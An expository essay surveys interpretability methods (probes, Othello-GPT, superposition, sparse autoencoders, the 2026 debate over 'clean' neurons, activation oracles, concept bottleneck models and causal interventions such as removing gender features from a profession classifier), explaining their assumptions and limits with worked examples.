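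The same formula weakens the evidence from the probes, because it can be rearranged to give the force as a weighted sum of three positions. A linear probe will therefore find the force in any activations that contain the two input positions and the predicted one, even if the network never calculates a force as a separate step. Liu and colleagues also simplified the problem by using the same sun in every system, and they used probes instead of fine-tuning the model on new tasks. Their results are good evidence that tokens and long histories make Newton's law harder to learn, but they don't yet show that the Newtonian model would apply the law to a new task.

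According to both studies, a transformer can predict orbits very accurately without representing the force well. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, the Keplerian model also made better long-range predictions than the Newtonian one, so an objective that rewards only prediction does not favour the Newtonian model.

### What a finite number of queries leaves open

Finitely many queries can prove that a system follows a particular automaton only if the tester already knows a limit on the system's number of states. If two automata with $m$ and $n$ states differ at all, they differ on some string of at most $m+n-2$ letters. For the intended rule and the learned rule about a's, this maximum length is $2+3-2=3$, the length of "aaa". If the network might have had 30 states, the tester would have needed strings of up to 30 letters, of which there are more than two billion. For most trained networks,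 nobody knows a limit on the number of states. Weiss and colleagues note that even complete agreement between their two automata did not guarantee that either matched the network.

*Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (2026) therefore checks only whether a model is *sound*, meaning that it never produces an invalid continuation of a valid sequence. The paper notes that no method can guarantee to learn a model identical to the true rules from samples alone, even when a finite automaton describes those rules, whereas sound models are possible in theory. Its test case is chess, where finding one legal sequence that the model continues with an illegal move proves that the model isn't sound, but failing to find one doesn't prove that it is.

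Large input spaces make the tables impractical too. L\* must extend every state by every symbol and try every test ending on each result. With ten states, ten endings and a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, this takes about ten million queries. The inductive bias probe avoids this table, but the tester has to propose the states first, which Vafa and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation.

Even a perfectly recovered automaton describes only behaviour. One network might track the three states directly, while another might count the a's exactly and then check whether the count is one. The second network has an internal category for "exactly three a's", but L\* merges it with every other count above one because no continuation separates them. Someone would have to inspect the activations to tell the two networks apart, as with the earlier networks that had identical outputs but different internals.

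## Reading candidate categories from activations and weights

Activations can distinguish a network that counts every "a" from one that stops counting at two. The first network's activations must change between "aaa" and "aaaa", while the second's can stay the same. Activations are unlabelled lists of hundreds or thousands of numbers, and every method of reading them makes assumptions about either which categories to look for or how the network stores them.

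### Probes

With a probe, the researcher names the category beforehand. The researcher records the activations $h$ that the network produces for inputs inside and outside the category, then trains a small classifier to tell the two groups apart. For a yes-or-no category, a linear probe computes

$$p(\text{yes}\mid h)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(w\cdot h+b)}}.$$

Training adjusts only $w$ and $b$ to lower the probe's cross-entropy, and leaves the network unchanged. If the probe does well on new inputs, the activations contain the category, and one can read it along the direction $w$.

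Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* describes an even simpler version, which averages the activations for many texts about cats. In its example of a network with three neurons, the average is $(0.8, 0, 0.35)$, and the direction from zero to that point represents cats. Subtracting the average for other texts is safer. If that average were $(0.7, 0, 0.05)$, most of the 0.8 would have nothing to do with cats, and the difference, $(0.1, 0, 0.3)$, would point mainly along the third neuron.

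A successful probe doesn't show that the network uses the category. Suppose a classifier's last hidden layer has one unit for shape and one for colour, with output weights $(1, 0)$. A probe can read colour perfectly from this layer, although colour never affects the answer. In *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) grade claims about a feature on a scale, from claims that it is present in the activations to claims that it explains the network's computation. They place a successful probe near the lower end and require an intervention for claims near the upper end.

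A probe can also succeed for reasons that have little to do with the network. With 512 activations per input and only 500 examples, a linear probe can usually fit any labels, including random ones. Testing the probe on new inputs exposes this overfitting. A large nonlinear probe may also compute the category itself from whatever information the activations contain. Running the same probe on an untrained copy of the network gives a baseline for both problems.

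### The board inside Othello-GPT

The best-known use of probes concerns Othello, a game in which two players, black and white, take turns placing discs on a board of 64 squares. A move is legal if it traps a straight line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's discs. The trapped discs then change colour, so a disc's colour depends on much of the game so far and not just on who placed it.

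Kenneth Li and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a transformer called Othello-GPT on lists of moves. Its only task was to predict the next move, and nobody gave it the rules or showed it a board. To find out whether it had nevertheless formed a representation of the board, they trained a probe for each square, with the three possible answers "empty", "black" and "white". A linear probe with three answers has a weight vector $w_k$ and a constant $b_k$ for each of them:

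$$p(k\mid h)=\frac{e^{w_k\cdot h+b_k}}{\sum_j e^{w_j\cdot h+b_j}}.$$

Linear probes did poorly at this, but probes with a hidden layer did well, so the model seemed to represent the board nonlinearly.

Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, changed the categories instead of the probe. They labelled each disc as belonging to the player whose turn it was ("mine") or to the opponent ("yours"), and linear probes then worked well.

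A short calculation shows how the choice of labels can matter so much. Let $m$ be $+1$ for a disc that is "mine" and $-1$ for one that is "yours". Let $t$ be $+1$ when it is black's turn and $-1$ when it is white's, and let $c$ be $+1$ for a black disc and $-1$ for a white one. Then $c=mt$:

| Disc | Turn | $m$ | $t$ | $c=mt$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| mine | black | 1 | 1 | 1 (black) |
| mine | white | 1 | −1 | −1 (white) |
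| yours | black | −1 | 1 | −1 (white) |
| yours | white | −1 | −1 | 1 (black) |

Suppose the network has one direction for $m$ and another for $t$. A linear probe for colour computes a score $\alpha m+\beta t+\delta$ and is right when the score has the same sign as $c$, that is, when $c(\alpha m+\beta t+\delta)$ is positive. Since $cm=t$ and $ct=m$, this product equals $\alpha t+\beta m+\delta c$, which sums to zero over the four rows. It therefore can't be positive in all of them, so the probe gets at least one row wrong, whatever its weights.

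Two hidden units are enough, because $|m+t|-1$ equals $c$ in every row and two ReLU units can compute the absolute value. So a nonlinear probe can succeed by combining "mine or yours" with "whose turn is it", even if the network never represents colour itself. A researcher who suspects this can test it by fitting a linear colour probe only to positions where it is black's turn. The probe should work on those positions, because "black" and "mine" mean the same thing there, and it should give the opposite answers on white's turns.

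The original linear probes failed, but this ruled out only a linear representation of black and white. The model could still have had other categories from which colour could be computed. Even successful probes do not show how consistently a model uses its representation of the board. A probe could usually find the current intersection in the activations of Vafa and colleagues' taxi model, but the model was still inconsistent.

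### Whether the objective predicts "mine" and "yours"

Someone who knew the rules of Othello could have guessed the better categories, "mine" and "yours", without examining the network's internals. For either player, a move to an empty square is legal if a straight line of one or more of your discs runs from that square to one of mine. If every disc changed colour and the turn passed to the other player, the same moves would be legal. So if players choose among legal moves at random, the best possible predictions depend only on which discs are "mine" and which are "yours".

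The network's design also favours these categories. A transformer applies the same weights at every move. A unit that responds to the pattern "empty, yours, mine" is useful on every turn, while one that responds to "empty, white, black" is useful only when black is about to move. A network that stored colours would need a second set of units for white, and both sets would have to depend on whose turn it is.

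But the objective doesn't rule out a network that stores black and white and converts them just before it predicts a move. Both descriptions of the board contain the same information once the network knows whose turn it is. The Myhill–Nerode definition of a state doesn't settle the matter either. It puts two histories in the same state if they lead to colour-reversed boards with opposite players to move. Such pairs occur only if a player has had to pass, because each move adds one disc and the number of discs otherwise shows whose turn it is.

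The theory of belief states also doesn't settle whether a model linearly represents black and white or "mine" and "yours". If a model had a separate direction for every possible position, a linear probe could read either pair equally easily. A real model has far fewer activations than there are Othello positions, so it must compress them, and the theory alone doesn't determine how. The objective and the design made "mine" and "yours" more likely, but only the probes could show that the model represented them linearly.

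### More features than dimensions

Probes can't find a category that nobody has thought of. One alternative is to examine what activates each of the network's neurons, as Olah and colleagues did. Many neurons are *polysemantic*, meaning that they respond to several apparently unrelated things. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* collects earlier observations of this kind. In one, the neurons examined in a small language model each responded to 3.6 identifiable patterns on average. In another, single neurons in image networks seemed no easier to interpret than random combinations of neurons.

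The most influential explanation is *superposition*, in which a layer represents more features than it has dimensions. In Astral Codex Ten's example, neurons 1 and 2 firing together mean "cat", 1 and 3 mean "chair", and 2 and 3 mean "bread". Someone who looked only at neuron 1 would see it fire for both cats and chairs. With 100 neurons, 4,950 such pairs are possible. The drawback is *interference*. If a text mentions both a cat and a chair, all three neurons fire, including the pair that means "bread".

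In the usual mathematical model, each feature $i$ has a value $f_i$ and a direction $w_i$, and the activations are their weighted sum:

$$h=\sum_i f_i\,w_i.$$

Shi and colleagues use two features stored in one dimension to show when this can work. Suppose two independent features are each either 0 or 1, with the same probability $p$ of being 1, and the network stores only their difference, $h=f_1-f_2$. The best linear readout of $f_1$ explains half of its variance, because the other half of the variation in $h$ comes from $f_2$. A ReLU readout, which keeps $h$ when it is positive and otherwise returns 0, goes wrong only when both features are active. It explains a share of

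$$R^2=1-\frac{p}{1-p}$$

of the variance. This is 0.75 if each feature is active on 20% of inputs, 0.95 at 5% and 0.99 at 1%. Superposition therefore suits features that are rarely active, which probably includes most of the specific things that a language model has to know about.

The same mathematics limits linear probes. Shi and colleagues report that, in theoretical models, a single linear map that can recover every combination of active features needs a width that grows nearly with the square of the number of features active at once. Methods that search for the smallest set of active features can work with a width that grows almost in proportion to that number. A feature that a linear probe fails to find may therefore still be present in a form that a different method could read.

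A network can have polysemantic neurons without superposition. The network described earlier, with one unit for shape plus colour and another for shape minus colour, has two mixed neurons but only two features in two dimensions. Shi and colleagues make the same point about rotated directions and therefore define superposition by whether feature directions overlap.

### Sparse autoencoders

If features are directions and few of them are active at once, one can try to recover them from a large collection of activations without naming them first. A *sparse autoencoder* is a second network trained to rewrite each list of activations as a sum of a few directions from a large learned set, called a *dictionary*:

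$$\hat h=b+\sum_{i=1}^{F} f_i(h)\,d_i,\qquad f_i(h)=\max(0,\;e_i\cdot h+c_i).$$

Here $\hat h$ is the reconstruction, $d_i$ is a direction in the dictionary, and $f_i(h)$ measures how active it is. The autoencoder learns $b$, $d_i$, $e_i$ and $c_i$ by lowering the average of

$$\lVert h-\hat h\rVert^2+\lambda\sum_i f_i(h)\,\lVert d_i\rVert.$$

The squared error rewards accurate reconstruction, and the penalty term favours using few directions. A larger $\lambda$ makes the description sparser and less accurate. The factor $\lVert d_i\rVert$ stops the autoencoder from avoiding the penalty by shrinking the activity values and lengthening the directions.

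Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, extracted many interpretable features from a one-layer transformer this way. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, then Anthropic's medium-sized commercial model. They trained dictionaries of about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million directions on activations from the middle of the model's *residual stream*, the running total to which each layer adds its results.

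On average, fewer than 300 directions were active per token, which is fewer than one in 100,000 for the largest dictionary. In that dictionary, one direction responded to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge and another to discussions of brain science. In the smallest dictionary, a direction for transport infrastructure responded to bridges, tunnels and an aqueduct. Many directions responded to the same idea in several languages, and some also responded to relevant images, although Templeton and colleagues had trained the dictionaries only on text. Others responded both to code with security flaws and to general discussion of such flaws. Similar wording could hardly explain why a single direction responded to such different inputs.

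The dictionaries were far from complete. Templeton and colleagues report that the reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance, so up to 35% may have been unexplained. About 65% of the directions in the largest dictionary were never active in a sample of 10 million tokens, which leaves roughly 12 million in use. The researchers chose their main examples because they were easy to interpret. They also warn against reading too much into a feature that responds to deception, since a model can represent lying without itself lying.

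The scores that researchers use to judge dictionaries can also mislead. Shi and colleagues report that autoencoders whose directions barely moved from their random starting values scored nearly as well as fully trained ones on several common evaluations. A direction with a clear description may therefore reflect patterns in the text that would show up along many random directions. A dictionary's score is more informative when researchers can compare it with a nearly random dictionary's score on the same evaluation.

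### How dictionary size changes the categories

The autoencoder has a training objective of its own, and this also leaves room for categories that differ from the network's. Suppose a network represents "animal", "cat" and "dog" along three perpendicular directions. A text about cats has activations $(1,1,0)$ and a text about dogs $(1,0,1)$. Setting the constant $b$ to zero, here are three dictionaries that could describe these activations:

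| Dictionary | Directions | Squared error | Total activity |
|---|---|---|---|
| One shared direction | $(2,1,1)/\sqrt6$ | 0.5 | 1.22 |
| One direction per animal | $(1,1,0)/\sqrt2$ and $(1,0,1)/\sqrt2$ | 0 | 1.41 |
| The network's own features | $(1,0,0)$, $(0,1,0)$ and $(0,0,1)$ | 0 | 2 |

The best dictionary with only one direction groups cats and dogs together. A dictionary with two directions separates them and has a lower loss unless the penalty is very large. The network's own features also reconstruct the activations perfectly, but their loss is higher than the two-direction dictionary's for every positive $\lambda$, because each text needs two active directions instead of one. An autoencoder with room for three directions would therefore have a lower loss if it left one unused, and it would have no separate direction for "animal" even if later layers of the network used that direction.

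Leask and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, reported that dictionaries of different sizes yield different features. Templeton and colleagues found that a dictionary generally had to be larger to include a direction for a rarer concept. Shi and colleagues' list of known problems includes the splitting of one network feature into several dictionary entries and differences between dictionaries trained from different random seeds. Astral Codex Ten adds that different teams had made conflicting maps of the same model, and that a feature labelled "God" might respond to almost any awe-inspiring text.

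One response is that a dictionary's size sets its level of detail, like the scale of a map. A large dictionary may have a direction for one bridge, while a small one has a direction for transport infrastructure, and both can describe the activations correctly. But this defence doesn't apply to the missing "animal" direction, which the network in the example does have. To show that a grouping belongs to the network and not to the autoencoder, a researcher has to find it with several dictionary sizes and seeds, or test it directly by intervention.

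Autoencoders describe activations but not the calculation that produces them, so researchers have also tried to decompose that calculation. *Transcoders* are trained to reproduce a layer's output from its input, again using a few active units at a time. Other methods split the trained weights into components. These methods can suggest how one category contributes to another, but they depend on assumptions about what a simple description looks like.

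### The neuron for cats and cars

In October 2026, a public dispute began over whether researchers had ever needed dictionaries. Nick Cammarata, one of the researchers behind *Zoom In*, now works at Goodfire, a company that studies the internals of AI models. In his essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, he argued that his field had misread its evidence for superposition.

Cammarata's main example is neuron 4e:55 in InceptionV1, which fires for cat faces and the fronts of cars. He now thinks it responds to a V shape. According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'*, the neuron also fires for fox faces and V-shaped flames, and rounded shapes push its activity the other way. HeadTopics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions* adds the corner of a pool table and the nose of a bullet train. If Cammarata is right, the neuron has one internal category,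 and it seemed to have two only because researchers described it with nouns.

Cammarata calls the general pattern *recursive generalisation*. A neuron begins by responding to one pattern and gradually extends to related ones. Superposition would instead put unrelated things in one neuron because they rarely occur together. *I Can See Everything*, by thezvi, quotes the essay's example of a neuron that first responded to the letters "iy", later to "diy" as well, and finally to the phrase "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Cammarata also describes a neuron that fired for "pr", for some strings of encoded characters and for some Bengali text. When he decoded the strings, he found words beginning with "pr".

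These explanations are appealing, but people can often find something that a small set of pictures has in common. Suppose a description such as "has a pointed part" is true of half of all pictures. The chance that it fits ten unrelated pictures is 1 in 1,024, so someone who thought of 1,000 independent descriptions like this should expect about one to fit by chance. The V-shape explanation is more convincing because it also gives the right result for pictures outside the original set, such as the pool table. A stricter test would be to check that plain V shapes excite the neuron and round-faced cats do not. The explanation would also have to account for cat legs, which Olah and colleagues had found make the neuron fire. HeadTopics reports that a 30 October revision of the essay states that the neuron does still detect cats and cars, with the V shape as their common feature.

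Cammarata's broader claim rests on a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, an open language model. The audit separately counts the positive and negative ends of each neuron's activity, called *neuron poles*. He estimates that roughly 90% of poles have one main function, often with minor related ones. About 7% have two related functions, and he doesn't yet understand the remaining 2 to 4%. In 2023, a project he started at OpenAI could interpret only 1.7% of the neurons in an older model, GPT-2 XL.

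The 1.7% and 90% figures come from different models and use different standards, so, as thezvi points out, they should not be read as a rise. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports a closer comparison, in which Cammarata re-examined a random sample of 500 neurons from GPT-2 XL with modern AI tools and judged that about 70% had one main meaning. The sample is large enough, with a sampling error of only about 4 percentage points either way. But the tools and the definition of success both changed, so nobody can tell how much of the increase comes from each.

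Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, thinks the definition is too loose. In IBTimes UK he said, in effect, that several of the essay's examples still look polysemantic to him, and he called the work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability". Whether the "do it yourself" neuron counts as polysemantic depends on the definition. Its patterns share a history, but a researcher would still have to list them separately to predict when it fires.

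Neuron 4e:55 passes on a single number, so later layers receive the same signal from it whether a cat or a car excites it. At that point the network does group the two. Later layers can combine this signal with others, such as signals for fur or headlights, and treat cats and cars differently. So "V shape" could correctly describe the neuron's category without helping much to explain why the network answers "cat".

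Hindustan Times describes Nanda's concern that understanding part of what each neuron does can't guarantee a complete picture, because a harmless-looking neuron may have a different role when it fires together with others. HeadTopics reports the related objection that a full explanation has to show how neurons connect into circuits. But Cammarata argues that mapping a whole network may be easier than searching for one vague concept such as "deception", because every neuron that researchers understand constrains the interpretation of its neighbours.

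Recent research on groups of neurons supports parts of both positions. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026) looks for sets of neurons in different layers that repeatedly work together. One set has six neurons in six layers, which promote words beginning with a vowel after "an". The researchers kept these six neurons, along with four that are always active, and removed all the others of the same type in those layers. The model's predictions hardly changed, with a median Kullback–Leibler divergence of 0.053. For comparison, assigning a 50% probability to something that happens 70% of the time produces a divergence of 0.082. Individual neurons were good building blocks in this case, as Cammarata would expect, but the category belonged to the group rather than to any single neuron.

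Goodfire followed the essay in November 2026 with a more technical paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, which reports that descriptions in words can predict with 95% accuracy when neurons fire. How much this figure means depends on how often the neurons fire on the test inputs. If a neuron fires on one token in twenty, predicting that it never fires is also right 95% of the time.

Earlier work on InceptionV1 suggests that dictionaries can find features that no single neuron represents clearly, even in a network with many clear neurons. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) applied sparse autoencoders to the network's early layers. It found curve detectors for angles missing from the known family of neurons, and split some mixed neurons into simpler features. The study covered only early layers, so it doesn't establish what 4e:55 detects.

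### Descriptions in words

Neurons and dictionary directions have no names, and there are too many for people to label by hand. Researchers therefore use language models to describe what each one responds to and to check the descriptions. Templeton and colleagues asked Claude 3 Opus to compare a feature's description with the texts that activated it, on a scale from 0 for irrelevant to 3 for a clear match. This measures whether the category is present when the feature is active. A feature that responds only to red cars could still score well under the description "cars", because texts about blue cars wouldn't activate it and so would never be rated. Detecting this requires looking for texts that fit the description but don't activate the feature.

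An *activation oracle* is a language model trained to take another model's activations as input and answer questions about them in ordinary words. *Activation Oracles* (2025) develops this approach, which does not require labelling features separately. A researcher might give the oracle the activations from one point in a conversation and ask which language the user speaks. The oracle is in effect a probe, but the researcher can choose the category after training by typing a question, without collecting labelled examples for each one.

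This flexibility makes the answers harder to interpret. Suppose the activations come from a sentence about Paris, and the oracle's answer is that the sentence concerns France. The model under study may have represented France, or it may have represented only the word "Paris" and the oracle inferred France from its own knowledge. The nonlinear probes of Othello-GPT had the same weakness, since they could compute a disc's colour from other categories. An oracle can infer much more than a probe with one hidden layer, because it is a much more capable system.

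A useful check is to give another copy of the language model the original text without any activations and ask it the same question. If it answers equally well, the oracle's answers don't show that the activations contain anything beyond the text. The oracle's answers are most informative about what the text doesn't reveal, such as a rule that the model learned in training and applies without mentioning it. Even then, the wording of a question can suggest an answer. Someone who asks whether a model represents a picture as a horse or a cow may never learn that the model is detecting a source tag.

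### Training a model to use named concepts

All these methods are attempts to interpret a network after training. The alternative is to give the network named categories during training and make its predictions depend on them. In a *concept bottleneck model*, one part of the network predicts a list of concepts from the input, and another predicts the answer from those concepts. Training lowers two losses at once, one for wrong concepts and one for wrong answers. A horse classifier of this kind might have to estimate "mane", "hooves" and "rider" before predicting "horse".

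A fixed list never covers everything that is useful for prediction, especially for a model that writes text. Later designs therefore add an unnamed channel for whatever the list leaves out. Steerling-8B, the language model that Madsen and colleagues trained with a library of more than 33,000 concepts, works along these lines. In simplified form, its score for a possible next token $y$ is

$$\text{score}(y)=\sum_k c_k\,(v_k\cdot W_y)+u\cdot W_y,$$

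where $c_k$ is the strength of concept $k$, $v_k$ is its direction, $u$ is the unnamed remainder, and $W_y$ contains the output weights for the token. Suppose the token "goal" gets 2 points from "sports", 0.5 from "business" and 1.5 from the remainder. The three contributions add up exactly to its score of 4, so nobody has to estimate them afterwards. A researcher can also set the strength of "sports" to zero and calculate the direct effect on the score at once.

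Madsen and colleagues obtained the concept labels by building a system that extracted hundreds of millions of tags from documents, merged them into the library, and used them to label more than a trillion tokens. The concept module accounts for 4% of the model's weights. In experiments that covered a thousandfold range of computing power, adding such a module made prediction slightly worse, but the difference didn't grow with scale. The models also became better at predicting the named concepts and relied less on the remainder. The results are encouraging, but they come from the company that sells the approach and rest partly on its own measures of interpretability.

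Although the arithmetic is exact, the names may be inaccurate. Designs with an unnamed channel often include a loss that keeps its directions perpendicular to those of the named concepts. This is intended to make the two carry different information, but doesn't guarantee it. For example, if "sports" is active along $(1,0)$ and an unnamed feature is active along $(0,1)$ on exactly the same inputs, they carry identical information. Setting "sports" to zero would then leave a complete copy of that information in the unnamed channel.

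The choice of concepts also matters. If the list for the horse classifier had omitted "source tag", the tag could still have influenced the answer through the remainder or through a named concept. For example, if the tag appeared mostly on training pictures with riders, the network might raise its estimate of "rider" whenever the tag was present. For a tagged picture without a rider, its explanation would then wrongly list "rider" as a reason for the answer.

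## Checking that a category found inside is one the system uses

A language model that screens résumés may represent each applicant's gender without using it to score them. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (Fel, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the concepts a model represents from those it relies on. The résumé model relies on gender if changing only the gender would change its score.

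A network can represent a category that a particular output doesn't depend on, because the category is useful for other outputs. For example, a language model needs gender to choose pronouns, even if some of its other outputs don't depend on gender. *Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) cites a case measured by Konrad and colleagues, in which a linear probe could read the moral framing of a text from a pretrained language model, but the framing had no measurable effect on the model's verdicts. The framing's direction in the activations was almost at right angles to the direction that determined the verdict.

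A category can also predict an output without causing it. In *Position*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) use the example of activations that predict when a model will refuse a request. An earlier layer may represent something else, such as violent wording, that affects both these activations and the refusal. Changing the activations would then not change the refusal. A probe's accuracy doesn't show whether the activations cause the refusal, so the researcher has to change them and check whether the model still refuses.

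### Checking the probe first

Before intervening, it is worth checking that the probe's success says something about the network. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a test for this. They trained probes to read parts of speech, such as noun or verb, from the activations of ELMo, a language model from 2018. Then they gave every distinct word in the vocabulary a random tag from the same set of 45 and trained the same kind of probe to predict it. ELMo can't have learned these tags, so the probe can succeed only by recognising each word and memorising its tag. Hewitt and Liang call this a *control task*, and the difference between the two accuracies is the probe's *selectivity*:

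| Probe | Parts of speech | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The probe with 1,000 hidden units was barely more accurate on real parts of speech than the linear one, but it was far better at memorising. Its high score is therefore weaker evidence about ELMo. Selectivity can also change a comparison between layers. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% and 96.6%), but it was more selective on the second (31.4, against 26.0 on the first). The first layer may simply make the word easier to recognise, and a probe can often guess the part of speech from the word.

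Random tags are not always a fair comparison. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that "love" can be a noun or a verb, but always has the same tag in the control task. The best strategy for the control task is pure memorisation, which is a different kind of problem. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports a probe that reached 74.48% on random tags and so looked unselective, although other tests had indicated that it was selective. The paper questions the assumption that success on random tags must come from the probe alone. The activations contain the word's identity, which is most of what the control task requires.

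A better control preserves the shortcut that the researcher suspects the probe is using. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) used probes to predict which activations from a model's written reasoning would succeed when copied into another run. Activations from early in the reasoning succeeded more often, so a probe could score well using position alone. One control therefore shuffled the labels only among activations from the same position. All 50 probes in the main analysis beat this control, by an average of 0.284 AUC for one model and 0.263 for the other.

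Probes can learn shortcuts that random labels would probably not expose. Yoshida, Kudo and colleagues (2026), in *Signals Are Present, Predictions Fail*, studied models that take both pictures and text. They showed the models diagrams of five labelled shapes (nodes) connected by arrows. They then trained linear probes to answer questions such as "What color is node A?" from the activations for one small patch of the picture. In pilot experiments, the probes reached 100% accuracy on some patches because they had learned to output the colour in the patch, whether or not the patch showed node A. Other probes used the shape in the patch or its position.

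The probe's own training objective was underspecified, because reading the local colour lowered its loss, just as reading the source tag lowered the horse classifier's loss. Yoshida and colleagues added an equal number of diagrams without node A, for which the right answer was "none". A probe that reported the local colour now made errors, and the shortcut disappeared.

### Removing, swapping and strengthening a feature

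Suppose a feature has direction $d$, of length 1, and strength $f=d\cdot h$ in the activations $h$. A researcher can change it in three ways:

$$\text{remove: } h-(f-\bar f)\,d,\qquad \text{swap: } h+(f'-f)\,d,\qquad \text{strengthen: } h+\alpha\,d.$$

Here $\bar f$ is zero or the feature's average strength, $f'$ is its strength on another input, and $\alpha$ is a number the researcher chooses. The rest of the network then runs as usual.

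*Removal*, or ablation, tests whether the output depends on the feature. The result can depend on the replacement value $\bar f$. A feature with strength 5 on every input can't distinguish any two inputs, but setting it to zero may still disrupt the whole network. Setting it to its average changes nothing. If removal changes the output more than a comparable random change does, the system was using something in the removed part on those inputs. If the output stays the same, the system may still use the feature, because a second copy can take over, as with redundant cues in an input.

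Yoshida and colleagues tested removal on Qwen3-VL-8B. They took every position in the picture where the probe beat chance and replaced its activations with an average over all pictures and positions. For comparison, they did the same at an equal number of random positions. In a middle layer of the part that processes pictures, replacing the probe's positions reduced accuracy on the shape of node A by 46.7 percentage points more than replacing random ones. The model therefore uses some information at those positions. But the replacement erased everything there, so the result doesn't show whether the model uses the direction the probe found.

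Two of their other results show when removal is uninformative. The probes could read the direction of an arrow better than chance, but the model itself answered that question correctly only 53.9% of the time, against 50% for guessing, so its accuracy could hardly fall further. For the number of arrows, the probes beat chance at practically every position, so both versions of the test replaced the same activations and their results did not differ. When Yoshida and colleagues limited the test to the half of the positions where the probes did better, accuracy fell by 14.9 to 21.7 points more than with random positions, except in the last layer tested.

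Their threshold for a successful probe was also lenient, because they compared the best accuracy across many positions with the accuracy expected from guessing at one. With 200 test diagrams and two possible answers, the best of 100 independent guessing probes would typically score about 59%. Positions in a picture are not independent, so the best score from guessing would be lower than that, but a best score slightly above 50% in the picture is still weak evidence that the model represents arrow direction.

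*Swapping* replaces the feature's strength with its strength on another input. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, give the example of "The teacher" and "The teachers". They measure the output by $m=\log P(\text{are})-\log P(\text{is})$ and define the effect of an activation $a$ as

$$m(\text{teacher, with } a \text{ from teachers})-m(\text{teacher}).$$

Suppose $m$ is $-3$ for "The teacher" and $3$ for "The teachers", and swapping one feature raises it from $-3$ to $1.5$. The feature accounts for 4.5 of the total difference of 6. Swapping a feature supports a more specific claim than removing it does, because it shows that the difference in this feature helps produce the difference between the two answers. The two inputs should differ only in the category of interest. If they also differed in tense, the feature might represent tense instead.

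*Strengthening*, or steering, pushes the activations along the direction. It shows that the direction can affect the output, but not that it does so in ordinary use. For example, if a unit strongly affects the output but no ordinary input activates it, strengthening it would change the answer, while removing or swapping it would do nothing. Large pushes can also damage a model's answers in general, so researchers have to measure whether the text still makes sense.

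According to Joshi and colleagues, a successful intervention on refusal shows that changing the targeted activations changes refusal under the conditions tested. It doesn't show that those activations are *the* refusal mechanism, or that the result will hold for new prompts designed to get around refusals. An average effect over many prompts also doesn't show what would have happened on one particular prompt. Finding that out requires rerunning that prompt with the change.

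### Removing gender from a profession classifier

Marks and colleagues used removal to correct a classifier whose training data did not separate the intended category from a proxy. They trained the classifier, using the small language model Pythia-70M, to identify whether a short biography described a professor or a nurse. Every professor in the training set was a man and every nurse was a woman, so a classifier that recognised only gender could fit the training labels perfectly. They tested it on a set with equal numbers of male professors, female professors, male nurses and female nurses.

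Marks and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on the language model's activations and looked for the features with the most influence on the classifier. Removing each feature in turn would have been slow, so they used slopes to estimate the effect of removing it. If $m$ is the output of interest, setting a feature of strength $f$ to zero changes $m$ by roughly $-f$ times the slope of $m$ with respect to $f$. This estimate can be wrong because the slope may change as $f$ falls to zero. For example, if $m=f^2$ and $f=2$, the true change is $-4$, but the slope at 2 is 4, which gives an estimate of $-8$. The average slope between 0 and 2 is 2, which gives the correct change of $-4$. They therefore averaged the slopes at ten points between the feature's original strength and zero.

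This left 67 features. For each one, they read the texts that activated it most and looked at which words became more or less likely when they removed it. They judged 55 irrelevant to profession, including some that promoted female-associated language in biographies of women. Then they set those 55 to zero.

| Classifier | Accuracy on profession | Accuracy on gender | Accuracy on profession in the worst group | Follows gender in conflicts |
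|---|---|---|---|---|
| As first trained | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% | 75.5% |
| 55 features removed | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% | 15.5% |
| Features removed, then retrained | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% | 8.9% |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% | 6.4% |

Accuracy on gender measures how often the classifier's answer matches the person's gender, with "professor" counted as male and "nurse" as female. On the balanced set, a perfect profession classifier would score 50%. The last column follows from the first two. Let $a$ be accuracy on profession for male professors and female nurses, where the cues agree, and $c$ for the other half. Accuracy on profession is $P=(a+c)/2$, and accuracy on gender is $G=(a+1-c)/2$. Subtracting gives

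$$1-c=G-P+\tfrac12,$$

which is the share of male nurses and female professors for whom the classifier followed gender. The original classifier followed it in about three quarters of these cases, so its internal category was mostly gender.

The classifier was retrained only on the original data, which had no male nurses or female professors, yet it nearly matched the one trained on balanced data. Once the gender features were gone, training on the original data favoured features that do identify the profession.

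The human judgements compare well with a method that had the unfair advantage of using the balanced labels. Marks and colleagues used those labels to choose the 55 features that contributed most to accuracy on gender. Removing those features gave the same accuracy on profession, 88.5%, but only 62.9% in the worst group. When they used the labels to choose 55 single neurons instead, the classifier reached just 75.5% on profession and still predicted gender with 73.2% accuracy. They found almost none of the neurons interpretable, although Cammarata's later audit of a much larger model suggests that this may depend partly on the model and the tools.

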